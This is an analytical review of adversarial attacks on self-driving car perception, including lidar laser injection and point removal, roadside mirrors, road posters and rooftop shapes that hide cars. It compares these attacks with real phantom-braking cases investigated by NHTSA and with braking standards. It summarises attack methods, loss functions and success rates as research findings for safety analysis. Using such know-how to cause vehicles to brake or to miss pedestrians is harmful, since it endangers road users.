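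The search found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could stop it from changing lanes, and one could cause an emergency stop. One flaw was probably a programming mistake, and the other eight came from margins or rules that were too cautious. The search covered planner versions that are now old, so current planners may not have the same flaws.

They then ran three of the flaws in a simulator with the complete driving software:

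- Autoware stopped about 10 metres before two cardboard boxes that stood beside an empty lane. It was still there after about 30 minutes, and the code confirmed that it would never move on.
- Apollo waited indefinitely at a stop sign because it counted two bicycles parked off the road among the traffic that had arrived first.
- Apollo abandoned a lane change because of a vehicle following it in its own lane, although the lane it wanted to enter was empty.

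Wan and colleagues also recorded lidar data in a car park while a person drove past a box and a rubbish bin. When they ran Autoware on the recording, it decided to stop in every frame. As in the tests by Lou and colleagues, the software did not control the car.

All these objects were real, and the planner received their correct positions, so the study does not show that a phantom can cause the same behaviour. Wan and colleagues left attacks on the sensors to future work. Still, the planner would probably respond the same way to a steady phantom in the same place, which would give an attacker more freedom because the phantom would not have to appear in the lane. To cause a permanent stop, however, the phantom would have to last as long as the cardboard boxes did. A mirror or a sheet on the road could in principle last that long, while a laser phantom would last only as long as the laser stayed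 on target.

Smaller margins would prevent some unnecessary stops but could bring the car too close to real objects. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the car's speed, since a slow car needs less room. This would help a car that has stopped for a harmless object to creep past it.

### Two safety controllers and five kinds of error

Many cars have safety controllers that can brake without waiting for a new plan. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested two of them in simulation. One was automatic emergency braking, which calculates the time to collision with the nearest object ahead:

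time to collision = distance / closing speed

The controller brakes hard if the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed, is below 1.2 seconds. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a stationary phantom would trigger hard braking within 36 metres. A phantom moving at the same speed and in the same direction as the car would never trigger it, because the closing speed is zero.

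The other controller was adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the vehicle ahead. At the same speed, that is 54 metres. If a moving phantom appears closer than this, the controller slows the car to restore the gap, even though there is no emergency.

The simulations covered motorway following, stop-and-go traffic, vehicles cutting in, parked vehicles partly blocking the lane, curved roads and traffic with several vehicles. Ganiuly and colleagues ran each scenario 120 times without errors for comparison. They measured collisions, distances, time to collision and the strength and smoothness of braking. They did not attack the lidar or the detector, but put errors directly into the detector's output:

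| Error | Main result |
|---|---|
| Phantom obstacle on a motorway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Vehicle ahead missing for more than 0.4 seconds on a motorway | Collisions in 27.3% of runs |
| Distance overestimated by 20% on a motorway | Braking began 0.5 seconds late on average |
| Distance underestimated | Emergency braking became 46.2% more frequent |
| Detections switching on and off | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

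Phantom objects caused unnecessary braking, which risked a collision with other traffic. In 38.7% of the runs with unnecessary braking, the gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards. Missed objects caused the most serious results. When a missed vehicle was detected again, the controller treated it as new and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late.

The 41.8% measures how often the controllers responded to the phantoms the researchers chose. It is not an attack success rate, because the phantom was already in the detector's output at the start of the test.

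In 72.6% of the false braking cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. A rule requiring detections in at least three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%, roughly as expected if most of the phantoms were that brief. The rule would do little against the phantoms in ATLAS, which last 32 scans. If the lidar completes ten scans per second, waiting for a third detection delays braking by 0.2 seconds, or 6 metres at motorway speed.

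Ganiuly and colleagues also tried limiting how abruptly braking could change and slowing the car when detections became unstable. Slowing the car reduced collisions with missed vehicles on the motorway from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs but lengthened journeys by 6.8%. With all three safeguards, false braking fell by 54.1%, less than the three-frame rule had achieved alone in the phantom tests. This may be because slowing the car when detections are unstable adds some unnecessary braking.

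Some of the published figures conflict. In the runs without errors, the lowest time to collision was 1.6 seconds, yet the emergency brake, which should act only below 1.2 seconds, came on in 6.1% of runs. The paper gives a maximum deceleration of 6.0 metres per second squared for emergency braking in these runs, but also reports that 4.8% of braking events without errors exceeded 6.5 metres per second squared. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The general pattern that phantoms cause false braking and missed objects cause collisions is much more credible, because it follows directly from how the controllers work.

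### Hard braking, lane changes and cars that will not move

Most of the evidence concerns braking. In tests on real vehicles, Autoware braked at 8 km/h for mirror phantoms produced by Yahia and colleagues, and an older version responded dangerously to laser injection in a closed-loop test. In simulation, Cao and colleagues reported that Apollo stopped suddenly, and both mirror studies reported rear-end collisions. This evidence firmly establishes that a phantom can make a driving system brake, but not how hard a real car would brake for one at ordinary road speeds.

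There is less evidence that a phantom can keep a car from moving. Cao and colleagues showed this in simulation, where a phantom kept Apollo waiting at a green light. Wan and colleagues reported the longest stops, but they used real objects rather than phantoms. In simulations by Bouferroum and colleagues, a car stopped for a phantom created by a mirror, and it could remain stuck if the phantom stayed in view and the planner found no way around it. A stuck car endangers its passengers less than hard braking does, but it may need a person's help before it can continue.

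The evidence is weakest for lane changes. It comes mainly from the planned paths in the study by Lou and colleagues, where a real parked car appeared to move. None of the studies described here shows a real vehicle swerving to avoid a phantom object.

That may partly reflect the low speeds of the physical tests. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops from 54 km/h in about 19 metres. At the same speed, a lane change of 3.5 metres at a moderate sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared takes about 2.2 seconds, in which the car travels 32 metres. If a phantom appears 25 metres ahead, the car has room to stop but not to change lanes. At 108 km/h, stopping takes 75 metres and the lane change about 65, so a planner might choose to steer away if the next lane were free, but nobody has tested a real car under those conditions.

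## What unnecessary braking does on real roads

When a car brakes hard for a phantom object, the main danger is that the vehicle behind will hit it, as happened in the simulations described earlier. A short calculation gives the exact condition for such a collision. The best evidence from public roads comes from cases where cars braked unnecessarily with no known attacker. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several such cases.

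### When the following car cannot stop

Suppose two cars are travelling in the same lane at the same speed v, with a gap g between them. The front car brakes for a phantom with deceleration a₁ and stops after a distance of v²/(2a₁). The driver behind needs a reaction time t before braking, and the second car covers a distance v·t in that time. It then brakes with deceleration a₂ and needs another v²/(2a₂) to stop. The second car hits the first if

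v · t + v²/(2a₂) > g + v²/(2a₁)

The left side is the distance the second car needs to stop, and the right side is the distance it has, measured from where it was when the front car began braking to the rear of the front car once that car has stopped.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough if the second car brakes no harder than the first, because the second car is then never slower than the first and the gap is smallest when both have stopped. If the second car could brake harder, the two might touch while both were still moving, even though the formula gave enough room.

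For example, two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 37.5 metres apart. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the second car brakes at 6 after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The second car travels 37.5 metres before it starts braking and needs another 52.1 metres to stop, for a total of 89.6 metres. It has only 76.6 metres available, which is the 37.5-metre gap plus the 39.1 metres the front car covers while stopping. The second car is therefore about 13 metres short and hits the stationary front car at 45 km/h.

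If both cars brake equally hard, the two braking distances cancel and the condition becomes

t > g / v

The quantity g/v is the time gap, the time the second car takes to cover the distance between the cars. In the example it is 1.5 seconds. The second car hits the first if its driver takes longer than that to react. Speed affects whether the cars collide only through the time gap, although a collision at a higher speed is more severe.

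Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Change to the example | Result | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 m short | 45 km/h |
| Second vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², as a loaded lorry might | 23.4 m short | 55 km/h |
| Gap of 50 m (2 seconds) | 0.5 m short | 9 km/h |
| Second car brakes at 8 m/s² | Stops just in time | None |
| Second car starts braking after 0.5 seconds | 12.0 m to spare | None |

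The last row illustrates how automatic emergency braking in the second car could help. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that such systems halve front-to-rear crashes. However, a half-second response is not guaranteed, because these systems usually brake only when a collision is imminent.

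A phantom that disappears quickly is much less dangerous. If the front car slows by Δv and then continues at the lower speed, and the second car does exactly the same t seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by Δv · t. For example, if the front car loses 9 metres per second (about 20 mph) and the second driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, a gap of 37.5 metres shrinks by 13.5 metres to 24. If both cars braked to a standstill instead, the gap would close completely.

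Rear-end crashes are common but seldom fatal. According to NHTSA's document, nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving cars and other light vehicles were reported to US police in 2019, with 574,000 injuries and 1,798 deaths. These figures cover all causes, and distracted or late-braking drivers probably account for far more of the crashes than cars that brake unnecessarily.

### Tesla drivers and "phantom braking"

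Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car suddenly slows for no visible reason. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into such reports about the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA (2022) listed 354 complaints and estimated that the inquiry covered 416,000 vehicles.

The cars slowed while adaptive cruise control was engaged, either by itself or as part of Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Automatic emergency braking, which runs separately in these cars and sounds a warning when it intervenes, was not involved.

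The inquiry ended on 29 June 2026 without a recall or any other action by Tesla. By then it covered 695,000 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) had received 1,182 complaints directly and obtained 25,731 reports from Tesla, for a total of 25,900 after removing duplicates. The agency identified no crashes or injuries.

Most complaints described a loss of 10 to 20 mph at motorway speed within one to three seconds. This is an average deceleration of 1.5 to 9 metres per second squared, so some drivers felt a gentle slowdown and others felt braking close to an emergency stop. The cars did not come to a halt, and drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. By the calculation above, a car following 1.5 seconds behind would lose 7 to 13 metres of its gap. A collision would require a driver to follow much more closely or react much later, which probably explains why so many reports included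 no crash.

According to the closing document, many of the events happened in sunshine on roads with shadows across them, and some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's change in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. Both findings hint that the software sometimes mistook harmless features of the road for obstacles, the same kind of error the posters on the road were designed to cause. They do not establish what the software detected in any particular case. Because these cars drive without lidar, the inquiry also provides no evidence about lidar phantoms.

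Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unnecessary braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. This looks like a real improvement, but complaints had also risen whenever the subject was in the news, so the counts partly reflect publicity. NHTSA closed the inquiry because it saw little demonstrated danger to drivers, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

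### Cruise and Zoox vehicles hit from behind

NHTSA's inquiries into the robotaxi companies Cruise and Zoox covered far fewer vehicles, but people had been injured. The Cruise inquiry began in December 2022, when NHTSA (2022) listed three crashes and two injuries in a fleet of about 242 vehicles. In all three crashes, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), the vehicle braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind.

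When the inquiry closed in August 2024, NHTSA (2024) had determined that Cruise vehicles contributed to ten crashes. In four of them, someone outside a car, such as a cyclist, was injured. The fleet had grown to 1,194 vehicles.

NHTSA also analysed 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's software braked hard, which gives a rate of about one crash for every 760. This rate does not measure the risk of unnecessary braking, because NHTSA selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. Many of them may have been correct responses to real hazards.

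Cruise's recall report lists three causes for the unexpected braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of someone close behind, its sensors could become less precise when that person was very near, or it could react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. The third cause is the closest to braking for a phantom object, while the first is closer to the prediction attack by Lou and colleagues, which made a real parked car appear about to move.

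Cruise disputed NHTSA's conclusion. It counted eight possibly related collisions instead of ten, and told the regulator that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. It still filed the recall in August 2024 at NHTSA's request, though it said its software updates had already greatly reduced the faults.

The inquiry into Zoox followed two crashes within five days in April 2024, both involving motorcycles, which Zoox describes in its recall report. In Las Vegas, its vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist riding alongside, just as a motorcyclist behind accelerated, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached quickly from behind and crossed the lane behind the vehicle, which braked because its software wrongly predicted a collision. Both Zoox vehicles had a safety driver on board.

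NHTSA (2025) eventually attributed four collisions, three of which caused an injury, to Zoox vehicles. Zoox updated its software during 2024 and filed a recall in March 2025. It argued throughout that the situations were unlikely and the harm was small, so neither fault was a safety defect. It reported no further cases after 28 April 2024, and none at all in its driverless robotaxis.

A follower who is going faster than the car ahead needs much more room, which makes crashes like these easier to understand. If the two speeds differ, the condition for a collision becomes

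v₂ · t + v₂²/(2a₂) > g + v₁²/(2a₁)

where v₁ is the speed of the front car and v₂ that of the follower. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and a motorcyclist behind reacts in one second and brakes at 6. At the same speed as the robotaxi, the motorcyclist needs a gap of about 12 metres. At 15 metres per second, the gap has to be 27.5 metres, and someone about to overtake will usually be closer than that.

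| Company | Vehicles covered | Crashes | Injuries | End of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 695,000 | 0 | 0 | June 2026, no action by Tesla |
| Cruise | 1,194 | 10 | 4 | August 2024, after a recall |
| Zoox | 258 | 4 | 3 | March 2025, after a recall |

The numbers are a poor basis for comparing the companies. NHTSA requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes, whereas much of the Tesla evidence comes from driver complaints. The robotaxis also drove in cities, among cyclists and motorcyclists, while the Tesla reports came mostly from faster roads. The difference in outcomes still fits the formula, because the Tesla cars slowed briefly with a driver ready to override them, and the robotaxis braked hard with someone close behind.

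### Natural errors and deliberate attacks

All three inquiries concerned natural errors or design faults. NHTSA's documents do not attribute any of the braking to an attacker, and researchers carried out all the phantom attacks described in earlier sections.

The inquiries still help show what an attack could do, because the following driver has the same time to react whether the front car brakes for a shadow or an injected phantom. They establish that cars on public roads brake unnecessarily despite their tracking and filtering, and that people behind them get hurt. They also suggest that cyclists and motorcyclists are especially vulnerable, which the simulations with a second car did not test.

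These incidents don't show how often an attack would succeed. The robotaxis mostly misjudged real people nearby, and a fault in predicting a motorcyclist's path reveals little about whether a detector would accept false lidar points. The crash rates don't apply to attacks either, because natural errors happen regardless of traffic, and most of the time nobody is dangerously close behind. An attacker could wait until a lorry was following too closely. The absence of crashes in the Tesla inquiry is therefore weak reassurance about deliberate phantoms, even if they caused exactly the same braking.

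Inquiries of this kind could also miss an attack. A driver would describe sudden braking on an empty road the same way whether a software error or a laser caused it, and a laser leaves nothing behind on the road. Repeated braking at one place might raise suspicion, but the shadow of a bridge would cause that too. An investigator would need the raw sensor data, not just the list of detected objects, to look for signs like points that lie behind a mirror or an object with no proper shadow. A mirror or poster is easier to trace if someone finds it before the attacker removes it.

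### How the US braking standard tests for false alarms

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which will require automatic emergency braking on all new vehicles of up to 4,536 kilograms sold in the United States. Most of its tests check that the vehicle brakes for another vehicle or a pedestrian, but others check for false activation, in which the vehicle brakes when it should not.

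The 2023 proposal included two false-activation scenarios, according to the legal news service JD Supra. In one, the vehicle drives over a steel trench plate, which covers a hole during roadworks. This is a sensible test for radar because the plate can return a strong echo even though a car can safely drive over it. In the other, the vehicle passes between parked vehicles without being on course to hit either. The final standard retains false-activation tests and bases the result on the peak additional deceleration, which is the braking the system adds to the driver's own.

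Neither scenario involves an attacker. The sensors receive genuine signals from a real plate and real parked vehicles, so the system only has to recognise that these are not in the way. A successful phantom attack makes the sensor data indicate a stationary vehicle directly ahead. The standard's other tests require the system to brake for such a vehicle, so a car could pass every test and still stop for a phantom.

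The two scenarios also cover little of ordinary driving. According to JD Supra, they are meant to set a baseline, and a system that passes both might still brake for an unusual shadow once in several thousand kilometres. Track tests are unlikely to find errors that rare.

The 2023 proposal also discussed recording data whenever automatic braking reduced the vehicle's speed by more than 12 mph. According to JD Supra, the stored data would include the time, the location, the speeds before and after braking, and camera images. These records would help distinguish a software fault from a poster attack, but camera images alone would not reveal false lidar points. In its final document, NHTSA treats data storage as a possible alternative to the false-activation tests.

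Carmakers object to the standard partly because they expect it to cause more unnecessary braking. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres to stop from that speed, and a system that has to start braking that far away has less time to confirm that the obstacle is real. Waiting to confirm it is also dangerous, as the delay that Uber added before the Tempe crash shows. NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

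The dispute is unresolved. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, NHTSA made small changes in November 2024 in response to the carmakers' petitions, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large manufacturers, challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the technology has not progressed as much as expected, and current systems still have difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Despite the title, the extension is only a proposal. NHTSA is also asking the public for data on false-positive braking and the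 risks of unexpected braking, so the false-activation requirements could still change.

The alliance welcomed the proposal but wants further changes. Its president said the current standard would make cars brake unpredictably and frustrate drivers, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report. The alliance has an interest in a weaker rule, but its technical point involves the same trade-off that designers of phantom filters face.

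US regulators have proposed a similar requirement for lorries and other heavy vehicles. Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA and FMCSA issue notice of proposed rulemaking requiring AEB systems* lists the same two false-activation scenarios, a steel plate and a pair of parked vehicles, so the proposed tests do not cover deliberate deception either.

### Blocked traffic and loss of trust

A car that stops for a phantom object and doesn't move again can block the traffic behind it. Cruise's robotaxis caused this problem without being attacked. Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Investigate GM's Cruise Robotaxi for Braking Issues* mentions multiple reports of driverless vehicles becoming immobilised in San Francisco, possibly stranding passengers and blocking lanes. NHTSA later found that none of the immobilisations it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the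 vehicle stood and whether its hazard lights made it easy to see. A stationary car just past a bend on a fast road would be much more dangerous than one in a city queue.

False braking also affects how much drivers trust the system. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, describes complaints that automatic brakes had reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to guardrails on a bend. NHTSA has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner lorries since May 2023. It received 18 complaints, some about lorries that stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026.

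After several false alarms, a driver may start to override the brakes out of habit. The Tesla drivers who pressed the accelerator on an empty road made the right choice, but the same reflex would be dangerous if the car had detected a pedestrian the driver hadn't seen. An attacker could therefore make a system less useful by causing repeated phantom braking, even without a crash, although nobody has measured this effect for deliberate attacks.

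## Why most published attacks hide real objects

Unnecessary braking has injured people, but most studies of attacks on 3D detectors try to make the detector miss real objects, according to Wang and colleagues, who developed the AdvRoad posters. Their table of earlier work supports this overall, but for lasers aimed at a lidar, it lists slightly more phantom attacks than hiding attacks.

### Counts by method and intended error

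The table by Wang and colleagues covers 14 works. Guesmi and Shafique's survey has one table of 13 attacks on lidar-only systems and another of 8 attacks on systems that combine sensors. The counts below exclude misplacement and misclassification. They include a work once for each remaining type of error it targets, so a work that both creates phantom objects and hides real ones appears in two columns.

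| Method | Phantom (Wang and colleagues) | Hiding (Wang and colleagues) | Phantom (Guesmi and Shafique) | Hiding (Guesmi and Shafique) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser signals sent to a lidar | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Shaped or reflective objects | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Patches, camouflage and posters for cameras | 1 | 5 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Points changed only in the data | Not covered | Not covered | 1 | 1 |
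| All methods | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 |

Most published attacks on cameras, and most that place objects in the scene, hide real objects. This is not true of laser attacks. One list has slightly more phantom attacks than hiding attacks, and the other has equal numbers of each. The counts are so small that one more paper could change which type is more common.

About half of the works in the smaller list also appear in the survey, so the two lists are not independent evidence. They also miss some phantom attacks. Shadow Hack is absent from Wang and colleagues' table because they have no category for reflective materials, and the survey predates the 2025 roadside mirror attack.

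Most of the survey's imbalance comes from sensor fusion. It lists 7 phantom attacks and 8 hiding attacks against lidar-only systems, but 2 phantom attacks and 7 hiding attacks against fused systems. A likely reason is that one object with an unusual shape and colouring can disturb the camera and the lidar together, whereas false lidar points usually conflict with the camera image. But phantom attacks can still succeed against fused systems. Guesmi and Shafique describe a 2021 attack that optimised a few dozen false points against a fusion detector and created a phantom car in over 95% of attempts at the most favourable distance, though only on recorded data.

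Other papers give different proportions because they cite for different purposes. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) cites eight works that hide objects and four that create phantoms, with two works in both groups. Its own attack hides objects, so similar work was more relevant to it. For lasers, *OBJVANISH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites five "injection" works and two "removal" works. These names refer to what happens to the points, so the counts don't show that phantom attacks are more common. One of the injection works, PLA-LiDAR, also hides real objects.

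Laser studies have also changed over time. In the survey's lidar-only table, the two studies from 2019 and 2020 create phantom objects. Of the five from 2023 and 2024, three create phantoms and four hide real objects, with some doing both. Any explanation of why most attacks hide objects therefore has to allow for the different history of laser research.

### The argument that hiding is deadlier

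Researchers who design attacks to hide objects usually justify the choice by saying that hiding objects is dangerous. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed the attack in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* to suppress detections because they consider missed objects the most serious problem. You and colleagues write that hiding attacks are regarded as the more dangerous type because they are more likely to cause a fatal collision.

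If the driving system doesn't detect a car or pedestrian in its path, it won't brake for them and the vehicle may hit them at full speed. A phantom object causes a collision only if the car's reaction puts it in someone else's path, usually that of a driver behind who still has some time to brake. In the earlier example of two cars travelling at 90 km/h, the second hit the first at 45 km/h. A car that struck an undetected obstacle at 90 km/h would have four times as much kinetic energy.

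Guesmi and Shafique describe a 2021 simulation in which hiding an object led directly to a collision. Apollo hit a specially shaped traffic cone in all 100 runs, even though the attack had to deceive both the camera and the lidar. Apollo never hit an ordinary cone.

The survey is less consistent about whether hiding attacks are more dangerous than phantoms. Guesmi and Shafique call hiding attacks "far more dangerous" than attacks that cause unnecessary stops in one passage, but later describe the two errors as "equally dangerous" because a phantom can make a car brake or swerve into an accident. Wang and colleagues also consider the risks similar. The robotaxi crashes showed that a sudden stop can injure people, so the disagreement is about how often this happens and how severe the injuries are.

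None of these papers measures that difference. A fair comparison would need the chance that each attack succeeds for long enough to affect the car, the chance that a crash follows, and the severity of the crash. Suppose half of all successful hiding attacks caused a crash, but only one in 50 successful phantom attacks did. Phantom attacks would have to succeed 25 times as often to cause the same number of crashes. They have one advantage, because trackers usually accept new objects faster than they drop existing ones. The argument that hiding is deadlier is convincing for a single successful attack, but it doesn't establish which type of attack would cause more harm overall.

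### Pedestrians that lidar detectors miss

Li and colleagues apply the argument about danger to pedestrians. Their attack, OBJVanish, looks for ways of carrying ordinary objects that make a person hard for a lidar detector to recognise. It starts from written descriptions that combine an action, an object and a pose. A generative model turns each description into a 3D shape, and a program inserts the shape into a lidar scan. The search then tries to minimise

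L = max(highest c among boxes near the person, 0.1)

where c is a box's confidence score and "near" means that its IoU with the person's true box exceeds a set limit. Lowering the score of one box is not enough if another still detects the person. The search gains nothing from pushing the highest score below 0.1.

For the physical test, participants reproduced ten of the resulting poses in front of a stationary vehicle with a 128-beam lidar. Li and colleagues counted a person as hidden only if no reported box reached an IoU of 0.1 with the person. This is a demanding rule, because even a badly placed box counts as a detection if it reaches that threshold. Across six detectors, the success rate was 81.6% to 90.6% when the person walked towards the vehicle and 72.0% to 83.2% when the person walked across its view.

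Much of this success does not depend on the optimisation. Across the six detectors, randomly chosen descriptions succeeded 71.0% of the time on average, and optimised ones 87.7%. A person carrying something bulky may therefore be hard to detect even if nobody is trying to deceive the car. The experiment measured only detections, and a driving system might still treat the person as an unclassified obstacle and stop.

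Experiments on hiding objects can also reveal ordinary safety problems, which gives researchers another reason to do them. Tu and colleagues state this reason, noting that cars sometimes carry furniture or sports equipment on their roofs. In their tests, an unmodified sofa shape on the roof hid the car in 23.3% of cases, and a slightly adjusted one hid it in 68.6%.

Phantom objects can also appear without an attacker, though. One lidar system mistook bushes for moving vehicles, and Tesla drivers have complained about sudden braking caused by false alarms. Ordinary safety testing is therefore a good reason to study phantoms as well as hiding.

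### Datasets that label real objects

Researchers may also choose hiding attacks because they are convenient. A driving dataset such as KITTI already contains thousands of real objects with labelled boxes, and a hiding attack can use these labels directly. This explanation is an inference from the methods of the papers discussed here, none of which states it.

The best-known rooftop attack illustrates how the labels help. Tu and colleagues started with a sphere, simulated how a lidar would scan it on a car's roof, and changed its shape to make the detector miss the car. They minimised the following sum, along with a term that kept the surface smooth:

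L_adv = Σ −IoU(y*, y) · log(1 − s)

Here y* is the labelled box of the real car, y is a box proposed by the detector, and s is its confidence score. The sum includes every box whose score and IoU with the real car both exceed 0.1. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a score of 0.9 contributes about 1.84. If a change to the rooftop object lowers the score to 0.2, the contribution falls to 0.18.

Every term contains y*, the box for the real car, so the calculation is impossible without it. After excluding cars with fewer than ten lidar points, Tu and colleagues used 6,864 cars from KITTI to design the object and 6,544 to test it. They also used KITTI's labels to measure success, counting a car as hidden if the detector found it with an IoU above 0.7 before the attack but not afterwards.

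The headline result was a success rate of 80%, but it depended heavily on the detector:

| Detector | Success of an object designed for it |
|---|---|
| PIXOR, using point density | 80.9% |
| PIXOR, using occupied cells | 77.3% |
| PointPillars | 57.5% |
| PointRCNN | 32.3% |

PointRCNN was harder to fool than PIXOR, an early grid-based detector, because each of the many points on a nearby car proposes a box. Its failure rate was close to zero near the lidar, where detecting a car is most urgent. An object designed for one version of PIXOR fooled PointPillars only 8.2% of the time.

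These results come from simulation and have been partly superseded. Tu and colleagues reduced the success rate against PIXOR from 77.3% to 14.4% by retraining it with random shapes on car roofs, even though they designed a new object to attack the retrained detector. Average precision on normal data rose slightly, from 74.37 to 74.92. In the comparable test on sparse phantoms described earlier, most attacks still succeeded after retraining, and the detectors became noticeably worse at finding difficult real cars. The popularity of hiding attacks therefore doesn't mean they are always harder to defend against.

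Labels also let researchers study many objects at once. You et al. combined results from thousands of scans into a map of the parts of a car that most influence a detector. When they altered the points in the most important directions first, they needed 30 one-degree sectors to hide all the targeted cars from PointPillars, compared with 50 when they chose sectors at random. They used cars 5 to 8 metres away, but the dataset had too few nearby pedestrians, so they included pedestrians up to 20 metres away.

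The need for labels is not a serious obstacle to phantom research. Wang and colleagues chose each poster's position, so they could create a box there without labeling the phantom by hand, then train the poster with the detector's ordinary loss function. A map of the important parts of a car might also help an attacker decide where to place the few false points a phantom needs.

The standard measures of success favour hiding attacks. Guesmi and Shafique list four measures of attack strength: recall at different IoU thresholds, average precision, average confidence and overall recall. A successful hiding attack should lower all four. A phantom object leaves recall unchanged if the detector still finds every real object, and it may barely change average precision. Researchers can therefore report a hiding attack using existing measures, but they have to define a separate success rate for a phantom.

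### Methods inherited from image attacks

The focus on hiding objects may also come from earlier research on cameras. Many early physical attacks on image recognition used printed stickers or patches, which researchers later adapted to 3D detection. All four patch attacks on camera-based 3D detectors in the table by Wang and colleagues hide objects, typically by attaching a pattern to a vehicle so that the detector no longer recognises it.

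Some of the mathematics of image attacks also carried over to lidar. Tu and colleagues suppress every relevant box around a car, an approach they took from a 2017 attack on image detectors. This shows that they borrowed a method, but the reason they gave for hiding cars was the danger of missed detections. It is an inference that image research steered the field towards hiding objects.

Adversarial patches can create false objects as well as hide real ones. Tu and colleagues describe an early sticker that made image classifiers report a class the attacker had chosen. The posters on the road are also patches, and they make detectors report vehicles that aren't there. Researchers inherited a way to change a model's output and could have used it to cause either error.

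This explanation fits the counts better than danger alone. Laser studies favour hiding less strongly than camera studies do, but the two should favour it equally if researchers chose their target only by its danger. Work on lasers grew out of experiments with false sensor signals, in which adding points was the natural first goal. *You Can't See Me*, a 2022 laser study, reported that no one had yet explored whether a physical attack could remove all of a real obstacle's points in realistic driving and affect the car's behaviour.

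### Removing points on newer lidars

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that adds light to remove points from the point cloud. As in point injection, a stronger false pulse replaces the real echo. But the false pulse's apparent distance is so short that the system discards it as too close to be valid, so neither the real point nor the false one remains.

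In tests with a moving vehicle, the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. The success rate measures removed points, not missed detections, so it is not directly comparable with the results of Tu and colleagues. The attack could cover up to 45 degrees horizontally, and it affected three lidar-based obstacle detectors and three fusion models.

The University of Florida (2022) announced an attack as the first to trick an autonomous vehicle's lidar into deleting data about obstacles. Wang and colleagues list a 2021 laser attack as also being a hiding attack, so the claim to be first is safest if it refers to deleting data at the physical sensor.

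The physical experiments used the older VLP-16. Another form of removal doesn't require the attacker to predict when the lidar will fire. In *WIP*, a short work-in-progress report, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) removed more than 72% of the points in a 10-by-10-metre area on next-generation lidars and made real vehicles disappear in physical tests. In the later sensor tests described above, removal also worked on several lidars that resisted the injection of chosen shapes.

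Hiding a real object takes less precision than creating a phantom. Suppose a false pulse arrives at a random moment while a lidar is detecting echoes from up to 100 metres away. If the pulse is strong enough, the real point disappears no matter where the false one lands. But the false point has only about a 1% chance of landing within half a metre of the distance chosen for a phantom. Randomising the lidar's pulse timing can therefore ruin a phantom's shape and still leave real objects hidden.

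Hiding also succeeded more often in one test where injection was possible. Guesmi and Shafique report that the PLA-LiDAR attack, on slowly moving vehicles with an older lidar, hid objects in 94.1% of attempts and created them in 78.9%. Both rates are high, and a single test is weak evidence that hiding generally works better.

Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, give the lack of defences as a reason to take removal seriously. They study jamming, in which an attacker floods the lidar with rapid pulses and randomises its points, and call it one of the most severe forms of lidar attack because no earlier work had stopped it effectively. They give this reason for their own research. Extending it to the wider preference for hiding is an inference, and it can't explain studies such as the rooftop attack of 2020.

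Yoshida and colleagues also propose a defence that weakens the argument. The real echo usually still reaches the sensor during jamming, but the lidar keeps only the strongest peak. Many modern lidars take several measurements at the same time. The attacker's pulses reach all the receivers together, while real echoes arrive at different times if they come from surfaces at different distances. They trained a neural network that uses this difference to remove the false pulses before the lidar calculates its points.

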